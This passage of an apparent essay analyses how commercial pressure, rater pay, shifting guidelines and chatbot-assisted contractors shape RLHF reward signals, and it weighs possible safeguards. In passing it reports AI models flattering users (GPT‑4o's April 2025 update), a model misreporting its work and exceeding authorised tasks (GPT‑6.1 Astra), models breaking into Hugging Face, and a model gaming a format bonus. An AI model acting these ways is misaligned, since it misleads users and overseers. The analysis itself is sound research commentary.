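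In this case OpenAI's instructions discourage flattery, but a company can use instructions to pursue other goals just as easily. OpenAI decides how much warmth counts as "appropriately warm". If it asked raters to favor a little more warmth to keep users, the ratings could change within days, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

Contractors on Project Lily also rate answers to prompts that other people wrote. The contractor has no stake in the user's quarrel, but she may see a summary of the user's past ChatGPT requests, which could help her judge whether an answer suits that person.

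The separation helps less when a user has the facts wrong. Tom's Hardware reports that Lily's contractors don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams check it more fully. A contractor can recognise gushing praise without knowing the subject, but she has to know that a belief is false to notice an answer politely endorsing it. The instruction could therefore remove the flattering tone but leave the agreement with false beliefs, unless another team catches it.

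By default, OpenAI can use conversations from its Free, Plus and Pro plans for model improvement, but not those from business customers. Lily's prompts therefore probably come mostly from consumers, and businesses may have little influence on this part of the reward signal.

### When the guidelines change

A Lily contractor said that the guidelines change frequently and have sometimes contradicted one another. This is one person's account, but it describes a direct cause of reward-signal drift. For example, 65% of contractors might choose the warmer of two answers under an old guide and 25% under a new one. If a company pooled all the ratings, the reward model would favour the warmer answer until new ratings made up 37.5% of the total. With 10,000 old comparisons, that would take 6,000 new ones. Deleting the old ratings would avoid this delay, but the company would also lose the information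 they contain about clarity and helpfulness.

Scoring several answers to the same prompt protects against a different kind of drift, in how harshly raters score. If contractors become harsher and give four answers 5, 4, 4 and 2 instead of 6, 5, 5 and 3, the ranking stays the same. A company that converts the scores into comparisons would lose nothing, but if it trained on the raw numbers, the harsher scoring would look like a fall in quality.

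### Google's rule against skipping

Google changed its raters' instructions in December 2024. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarizes a TechCrunch report on guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that evaluates answers from Google's Gemini models. Contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or mathematics. The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a consent form.

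Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that workers rating Google's Bard, Gemini's predecessor, were told in guidelines to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact-check. In one training example, they had to judge Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug.

The effect of a no-skipping rule depends on how the company uses the ratings. Suppose one answer to a medical question is correct but plain, and another is wrong but neatly formatted. Experts choose the correct answer 80% of the time. Non-experts mostly judge the layout and choose it 35% of the time. If two-thirds of the raters are non-experts, each answer wins half the comparisons, and a reward model would learn nothing about which is correct. The notes could prevent this if the company gives less weight to ratings that include them.

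Google told Engadget that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. It added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood. If the ratings are used only for measurement, they can't reinforce a wrong answer in training, though they could still influence which version of Gemini Google thinks is best. The leaked guidance shows what Google asked for, but not whether Gemini's answers got worse.

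The raters may have changed as well as the instructions. Outlook Business reports an allegation that GlobalLogic has gradually replaced experienced raters with lower-paid ones, which could cause rater drift.

### Pay, time limits and the expected answer

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, is the most detailed survey of this work. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. The Lily contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour, so the survey does not describe everyone who rates answers for an AI company.

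About 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, said he is paid for only five minutes if a five-minute video review takes him ten, which would halve his $15 hourly wage. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training tasks, described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. Even without such a limit, raters in the mouse-tracking experiment by de Langis and colleagues often skipped the later parts of answers.

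Raters had tight time limits and unclear measures of quality. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. One fact checker complained that the instructions had been revised three or four times in quick succession.

The union has a stake in these findings. It is organising GlobalLogic's raters to win better pay, and a claim that poor conditions make AI worse gives the public a reason to support the raters. Fortune (2025) reports that a GlobalLogic team leader had earlier circulated a union survey on pay and conditions. He said the company then introduced a new policy on its internal social channels and deleted posts about working conditions. The researchers tested the 2025 questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers are probably overrepresented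 among the respondents.

Some of the survey's headline figures are also imprecise. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that 87% of respondents are "regularly" assigned tasks they lack training for, but this seems to include people who said it happens about once a month. About 46% said it happens several times a week or more. The sample also includes writers and content moderators, who may never compare two answers from a language model. The survey is more reliable on specific practices, such as not paying for time beyond a task's limit, because workers at different companies describe them in similar terms.

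Quality checks can distort ratings even when raters have enough time. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a paper on how clients manage data work, argues that common practices undermine data quality. Workers describe one such practice, scoring raters on quality-control tasks. If these tasks have an expected answer, raters have a reason to guess what the employer wants.

Suppose a rater prefers answer A but thinks there is a 70% chance that the employer expects B. If the task is a check, she has a 70% chance of failing it if she gives her real opinion and a 30% chance if she chooses B. Suppose also that one task in 20 is a check, that each failure adds five percentage points to her risk of a week's unpaid suspension, and that she earns the survey's median of $435 a week. Giving her real opinion then costs her an average of about 44 cents per task, while a five-minute task pays $1.25. The check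 and suspension rates are invented, but 31% of the survey's respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those had received no pay during the suspension.

If 60% of raters prefer B and half of the others choose it to be safe, B wins 80% of the comparisons. The reward gap rises from 0.4 to 1.4. Starting from two equally likely answers, ideal training at strength 4 would then produce B more than 99% of the time, compared with 84% if all raters had chosen the answer they preferred. Raters would also agree more often, which the employer could take as a sign of better work.

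A GlobalLogic worker said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of answers they saw. That target may be reasonable for checking facts, but the researchers who supervised raters for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on only 73% of summaries, so nobody could reach 97% on such judgments without learning the employer's preferences.

### Contractors who stop judging

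Some contractors use chatbots to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. All three said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said companies had fired people for it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, the training company that employed two of the three, said it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

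Reviewers look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these signs appear in written critiques, so a contractor who asks a chatbot only for the scores, waits a few minutes and writes the critique without help would be much harder to catch. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, but that doesn't tell us the rate, and it leaves out everyone who wasn't caught.

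Employers can also suggest the shortcut. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, as saying that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something instead of spending an hour on research.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

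These shortcuts affect a reward model differently. If a share $\rho$ of the ratings comes from people who have stopped judging, the reward model learns from the mixture

$$P = (1-\rho)\,p + \rho\,q$$

where $p$ is the rate at which honest raters choose an answer and $q$ is the rate at which the others choose it. Suppose honest raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief 45% of the time, and 20% of the ratings come from one kind of shortcut. The last column shows how often a model that initially agreed 30% of the time would agree after ideal training at strength 4.

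| Source of the other 20% of ratings | Agreeing answer wins | Reward gap for agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters | 45% | −0.20 | 16% |
| Random choices | 46% | −0.16 | 18% |
| Deliberately reversed choices | 47% | −0.12 | 21% |
| A chatbot that prefers agreement 90% of the time | 54% | +0.16 | 45% |

Random choices shrink the gap but can't reverse it, and they shrink it most when honest raters nearly all agree. If 99% of honest raters reject dangerous advice, making 10% of the ratings random reduces the gap from 4.6 to 2.8. This weakens the contractors' signal relative to any other signal the company adds, such as users' votes. Allowing for random answers, as the 2017 work on video clips did, would correct the problem if the assumed share matched the true one.

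A contractor who always picks the worse answer does as much harm as two who choose at random. But one such contractor among 300 raters with equal workloads would reduce a gap of 1 only to about 0.99, so the contractor's doubt is mostly justified. It is less justified on a specialised topic with few raters, where one person may supply a large share of the comparisons.

Chatbot ratings are more dangerous because they tend to err in the same direction, so collecting more of them doesn't cancel the error. The 90% in the table is invented, but chatbots can share the bias that contractors are supposed to correct, as GPT‑4o did in the disputes that Cheng and colleagues used. A chatbot could also pass the consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, since it is likely to score the same item similarly each time. Companies openly use AI judges too, but they know which ratings came from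 those judges and can check them against human ones. That check fails if the supposedly human ratings came from a chatbot.

Contractors rarely see what happens to their ratings, so they can't tell outsiders whether OpenAI deleted the work of dismissed colleagues before training, or whether any released model changed because of that work. A company could estimate what share of its ratings come from chatbots by planting pairs on which chatbots usually choose a flawed answer. If supervised raters choose that answer 20% of the time, a chatbot chooses it 90% of the time and the whole pool chooses it 34% of the time, about a fifth of the ratings probably come from chatbots. Careless raters who choose at random would also raise the pool's figure, so the company would also need pairs on which chatbots and attentive people agree. Random choices would lower the pool's score on those pairs, but chatbot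 ratings would not.

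## Whether ratings can be kept independent of commercial pressure

Even if a company dismisses every contractor who rates with a chatbot and pays the others enough to read each answer to the end, its ratings could still serve its sales, because the contractors follow a guide the company wrote. The company doesn't tell users how to vote, but it decides whether to train on their votes and how much they count.

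Independence from the company differs from independence from commercial pressure. A decision is independent of commercial pressure if the company would have made the same decision even if it earned nothing from the result. A contractor on Project Lily who marks down flattery is following OpenAI's instructions, but those instructions probably pass this test, since flattery seems to bring users back. An instruction to reward more warmth in order to keep subscribers would fail, even if every contractor agreed with it.

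### When following instructions is a fault

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. In the extension role, they apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence role, they supply independent evidence about a fact (such as whether a dose is correct) or a community's views (such as whether people find a word offensive). In the authority role, they have some right to decide how the model behaves because they represent the wider population, and the designers have a reason to comply even when they disagree.

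Raters in the extension role, who apply the designers' judgment, are supposed to follow company instructions. The designers lose nothing by overruling a rater, since they only wanted their own view applied consistently. Commercial pressure can therefore reach the ratings through the designers, and treating raters better won't stop it. Any separation has to be between the people who write the rating guide and the people responsible for revenue.

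In the evidence role, instructions should not tell raters what to conclude. Telling them to check a dose against a reference book helps them find the truth, but telling them to prefer the reassuring answer spoils the evidence. Coyne allows the extension and evidence roles to overlap in one case, when the designers themselves want to follow an outside standard. The designers should then choose raters for their skill at applying that standard.

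Company control does the most damage when raters are meant to serve as an authority. Coyne calls treating them as both an authority and an extension of the company "flatly inconsistent", because their authority comes from their independence, and a company removes that independence when it picks raters who agree with it, trains them on worked examples and overrides them when they differ. The company can still choose the question and the method of counting votes, provided it does not interfere after that.

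Real projects mix the roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 project, which produced HH-RLHF, is closer to evidence. Its researchers let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't filter them by agreement, though they discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its raters as independent while keeping control of their judgments, so that blame for the model's behaviour seems to pass to them. A company that defended a flattering model by citing its users' votes would be doing something similar, because it chose to count those votes.

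Who should decide depends on the question. Coyne would leave tone mostly to the company, ask qualified people about facts, consult the community about offensive language, and let a representative group decide whether a model should take a stance on political controversies. Flattery can be a matter of tone, as when a model tells a user they have excellent instincts, or an error of fact, as when it agrees that muscle turns into fat. A company has no special right to decide facts.

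### What each safeguard can reach

Commercial interest can influence the process when a company hires and instructs raters, chooses which signals to collect, weights those signals, and picks a version to release. The table shows the most that each of six safeguards could do at each point if a company applied it in good faith.

| Safeguard | Hiring and instructions | Signals collected | Weights | Release |
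|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard of behaviour | Outsiders can compare leaked guides with it | No effect | No effect | Helps only if a test based on it can stop a launch |
| AI judges with written principles | Removes pay and time pressure, but the company still writes the principles | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Excluding or capping user approval | No effect | Exclusion removes the need to collect votes for training | Limits one signal | No effect |
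| Learned reward used last and briefly | No effect | No effect | Limits the pressure but not the weights | No effect |
| Public input | The public helps write the principles | No effect | No effect unless the public also sets them | No effect |
| Power to block a release | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can stop a bad version |

No safeguard covers every point, and only public input takes a decision away from the company. The others depend on the company's own restraint.

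### Written standards and AI judges

OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI still released a GPT‑4o update in April 2025 that flattered users, because none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI later concluded that it needs strong tests to back up its stated goals, and said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

A published standard still lets outsiders check a company's rating instructions against it. When reporters obtained the Project Lily guide, readers could see that its rule against flattery matched what OpenAI says in public. Instructions to favor more flattery would have visibly breached that standard. But very different models can satisfy a phrase like "appropriately warm", and the company can rewrite the standard. If it kept every dated version online, there would at least be a record of any change made for commercial reasons.

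AI judges make a written standard easier to apply. Coyne cites early studies in which feedback from a language model matched or outperformed human feedback on benchmarks at a much lower cost. An AI judge also has no wages to lose through suspension, so it has no reason to guess which answer the employer expects.

An AI judge follows the company's text closely, which gives the company more control. Coyne argues that an instruction such as "avoid harmfulness" is too vague to convey many of the designers' preferences, whereas the principles for an AI judge are usually specific enough to do so. In experiments by Findeis and colleagues, GPT‑4o matched most of a set of deliberately reversed verdicts after reading a short list of rules, which suggests how far this control could extend. A company could therefore change its reward signal within a day by adding a rule in favour of warmth, without persuading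 or retraining anyone.

The principles also leave gaps, which the judge fills from its own training. Coyne treats the judge's interpretation of a word such as "harmful" as a kind of evidence drawn from its huge body of training text. But a judge has usually had preference training as well. If a company trained its judge partly on users' votes, the judge could bias the reward signal toward flattery, even if that signal officially contained no votes.

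A company that keeps each version of its AI judge and the judge's principles can run all of them on the same anchor set and see exactly when the verdicts changed. To do the same with human raters, it would need a crossed design and access to the people who had followed the old instructions. An outside auditor could also check the AI judge this way if the company handed over the old versions.

### Limiting users' approval

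A company could leave users' votes out of the reward. That would remove the most likely cause of the April 2025 failure, but also useful evidence of mistakes. As a compromise, it could use votes to choose which conversations to review. Contractors would rate the disliked answers without knowing how the user had voted, so the votes would not affect their ratings.

Even if ratings are kept independent of commercial pressure, users' approval can still shape the model through the example conversations a company picks for supervised fine-tuning or an A/B test before launch.

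Capping the nominal weight on user approval is less drastic, but the cap is easy to set wrong. In the earlier invented example, where contractors favour correction by 0.5 and users favour agreement by 1.5, user approval outweighs the contractors' preference once its weight passes 25%. If the contractors' gap shrinks to 0.25, perhaps because some have started choosing at random, that threshold falls to about 14%. A cap of 20% would have been safe before the gap shrank and too high afterwards.

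A more robust rule would limit how many points users' approval can add to the difference in score between any two answers. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the contractors' signal keeps its full weight. Where contractors favour correction by 0.5, the correction stays at least 0.2 ahead, whatever the scale of the approval scores. Ideal training at strength 4 would then reduce agreement with a false belief from 30% to 16% or lower.

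The limit gives no protection when contractors see no difference between the answers. The 0.3 points then decide the outcome, and the same training would raise agreement from 30% to 59%. This could easily happen with polite endorsements of false beliefs, which contractors without subject knowledge are likely to miss. Shapira and colleagues propose a deduction for agreement, which would address this gap directly but needs a detector that can recognise these endorsements.

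### Using the learned reward last and briefly

Developers can also optimize less heavily against a doubtful reward. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a public Chinese base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, in eight stages. The team began with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. Stages on following instructions and using tools came next, and the team trained against a reward model only in the final stage.

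The team ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit each reward. A learned reward is especially vulnerable, so they used it last to shorten the time the model spends training against it. Even a simple reward can go wrong. In the search stage, the team offered a small bonus for putting the final answer in the required format, then removed it after the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

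For the last stage they used a reward model that other developers had released, and commissioned no new ratings. They took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but ignored the raters' choices, had the model being trained write its own answers, and subtracted points for excessive length. The table shows that model's win rates against an older OpenAI model, GPT-4-0314, on two sets of open-ended prompts, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

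| Prompts | Before the last stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% |

Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points. This is decent evidence that a short final stage can improve open-ended answers without much damage elsewhere. The results are little help in judging flattery, because none of the benchmarks measures sycophancy and no person judged the answers. This reward model could share the bias towards agreement that Shapira and colleagues found in other public reward models.

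Putting this stage last also has a drawback. Chang and colleagues point out that the order of the stages doesn't protect earlier gains, because every stage changes the same parameters. In trial runs, training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction-following, and prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, worsened scientific reasoning. If the final reward favours flattery, no later stage corrects it.

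Using an outside reward model separates the reward from the company's own raters and instructions, and anyone can test a public model. But the company still chooses which model to use, and could choose the one whose results sell best. The team say their order worked but don't claim it is the best. They didn't compare it with a run that used the same reward earlier or for longer, so the argument for using it last is reasonable but hasn't been tested directly.

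### Asking the public

In 2024, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues presented Collective Constitutional AI, a method in which people outside the company choose the principles that an AI judge applies. Coyne sees it as a mixture of authority and evidence, because the judge extends the views of a representative group instead of the designers' views.

Asking people to help write principles for a model, instead of rating its answers, could weaken the influence of momentary approval. Someone who presses thumbs-up is reacting to an answer that may have just taken their side, while someone who helps write a principle is thinking about how a model should treat everyone. The weak link in PRISM between people's stated wishes and their choices suggests that the two methods could produce different rewards. The principles may not always be wiser, though, because a majority could write ones that serve a minority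 badly.

OpenAI's collective alignment project of August 2025 was more limited. The company surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed some passages, but it decided which suggestions to accept. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about public opinion but had no authority over OpenAI. Authority would have given the company a reason to comply even with decisions it disliked.

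Either method could improve the principles, but the company would still choose how much weight they carried against users' votes and which finished model to launch. A representative group could make those decisions too, but only if the company agreed to be bound by them and gave the group enough information to judge their effects.

### Power to stop a release

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch, and to give more weight to the impressions of staff who talk to the model at length. Such a rule might have let the testers who found GPT‑4o slightly "off" stop the April update. But OpenAI did not specify in the promise which person or team would have the final say. It described how its managers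 intend to decide, without giving specialists the power to overrule them.

The best-known later test came in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October launch after internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what work it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The paper calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

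A model that misreports its own actions is deceptive, and deception was on OpenAI's 2025 list, so the decision is consistent with the promise. The decision also delayed an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to slacking on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

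The case is weaker evidence about user approval, because none of the three reports mentions flattery or an A/B test in which users preferred the model. The company's commercial interests may have favoured caution, since customers have little use for an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny after its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. A harder test would be deciding whether to release a model that users love but specialists distrust, as OpenAI had to do in April 2025.

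The public record on personality is mixed. OpenAI made GPT‑5 less validating than GPT‑4o, though the head of ChatGPT later reportedly worried that GPT‑5 wasn't connecting with users. Neither is evidence that OpenAI has blocked a launch. Outsiders usually never hear about a flattering candidate if the company cancels it before announcing it, so they can't tell whether OpenAI has kept this part of the promise.

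A company that wants to launch a model also hires and pays the people who could stop the launch. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest until researchers changed the arrangement for some of them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed, before the paper's experiment began, that the reports were unreliable. This was despite rules that barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board decertify firms for inaccurate reports.

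A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $850 at the time), according to a longer account of the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, so some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking them. Several of the auditors with the best reputations had reduced or closed their auditing business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

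The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new scheme for two years. It made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for a full audit and a modest profit.
3. Independent technical staff made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the auditors' readings.
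4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The fees ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third to 52,500 for the most accurate.

Under the old scheme, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new scheme reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The change was clear in the readings for particles from boiler chimneys. Under the old scheme, auditors reported a suspicious number of these readings at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

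| Share of particle readings just below the limit | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Some auditors worked under both schemes at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each auditor's reports across the two. So the same people reported differently depending on who had chosen, paid and checked them. The new scheme also reduced the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

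In a separate part of the project, the regulator more than doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants, from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations but rarely imposed costlier penalties, and pollution didn't fall significantly. The analysis was preliminary and its estimate too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the contrast suggests that extra checking does little unless somebody acts on the results.

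In a similar scheme for contractors, AI companies could pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign raters to projects, and other raters would re-check a fifth of the work. At 50 cents a rating, re-checking 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons would cost $1,000. Contractors would have less reason to guess what the company wanted, because it could no longer suspend them for answers it considered wrong.

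The comparison with Gujarat fails in part because a re-check there measures a quantity that exists whatever the auditor thinks, while a re-check of a rating produces another opinion. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of summaries. Suppose an honest rater matches the re-checker that often, while one who favours the employer's expected answer matches 60% of the time. An inspector would need about 100 re-checked ratings from each person to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one rating in five is re-checked, each person would have to supply 500 ratings, which is feasible for contractors but not for users who vote now and then.

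A plant gains directly from a false report, whereas an AI company needs to know what raters really think, because false ratings would damage its product. Commercial pressure acts mainly on the questions the company asks and how it uses the answers. If the company instructed raters to favour warmth, paying them through a neutral party wouldn't change that instruction, and independent raters would follow it faithfully.

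Gujarat's regulator also had a legal limit to enforce and could close plants. No law limits how often a chatbot may agree with its users' mistakes, so accurate ratings alone give a company no reason to change its model. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. They introduced the four changes together, so their experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of higher pay or re-checks.

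In one way, though, ratings are easier to check than pollution. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical scheme for supervising a cashier, in which the owner secretly adds $20 to the till and sees whether the cashier reports it. Doing the same for pollution would mean asking factories to pollute more. An outside auditor of ratings could secretly add pairs in which one answer contains a known factual error and see how often raters reject that answer. This would not work for questions of tone or morals, because nobody could say which answer was wrong.

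### The case against full independence

Commercial pressure also discourages developers from selling bad models. Companies that buy a model for legal, medical or programming work pay for accuracy, and they can switch to a competitor if it agrees with their mistakes. The market helped in April 2025, when users' mockery rather than an independent panel led OpenAI to withdraw an update that made its model too flattering.

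Customers' demand for accuracy protects some kinds of answer much better than others, and it works best when customers can recognise a mistake. A programmer soon notices that the code fails, but a person who receives flattering advice about a quarrel may never learn that it was poor, and may even think it fair, as some participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did. Personal advice is therefore probably among the least protected kinds of answer.

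Unsupervised raters aren't neutral either. Visitors to LMArena follow no company's instructions and earn nothing for their votes, yet in the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues they favoured agreement with users' invalid moral claims more than raters in the other two datasets did. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their contractors closely because raters in an earlier project had liked poor summaries. If a company stopped supervising its raters to make them independent, it could easily get more flattery and more careless work.

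Coyne adds two arguments for company control. First, developers have a legitimate interest in how their models speak to people, because their own reputation depends on it. Second, if a company can say that independent raters made the decisions, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for the harm that follows. When raters only extend the designers' judgment, responsibility stays with the company, which can fix the model. The case for company control is strongest for tone and much weaker for facts, where the company's preferences shouldn't matter, and for political questions, where responsibility to the public is a reason to give the public a say.

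Coyne recommends that companies replace the single overall verdict with separate rating projects for accuracy, tone, offensiveness and political controversy, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining votes. Experts would judge doses without hearing about the company's preferred tone, and a representative group would decide how the model handles elections. This would cost more, but it would make commercial interference easier to find. A change in the accuracy ratings after the company rewrote its tone guide, for example, would show that something had gone wrong.

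Someone would still have to combine the results into one reward signal. Coyne acknowledges that separate projects don't settle how much each should count, and notes that any single reward already contains such weights implicitly. A company worried about falling visits could raise the weight on warmth without changing any rater or instruction. Coyne suggests asking the same questions about the weights as about the ratings: whether the designers may set them as they like, whether there is evidence about the right balance, or whether a representative group should decide.
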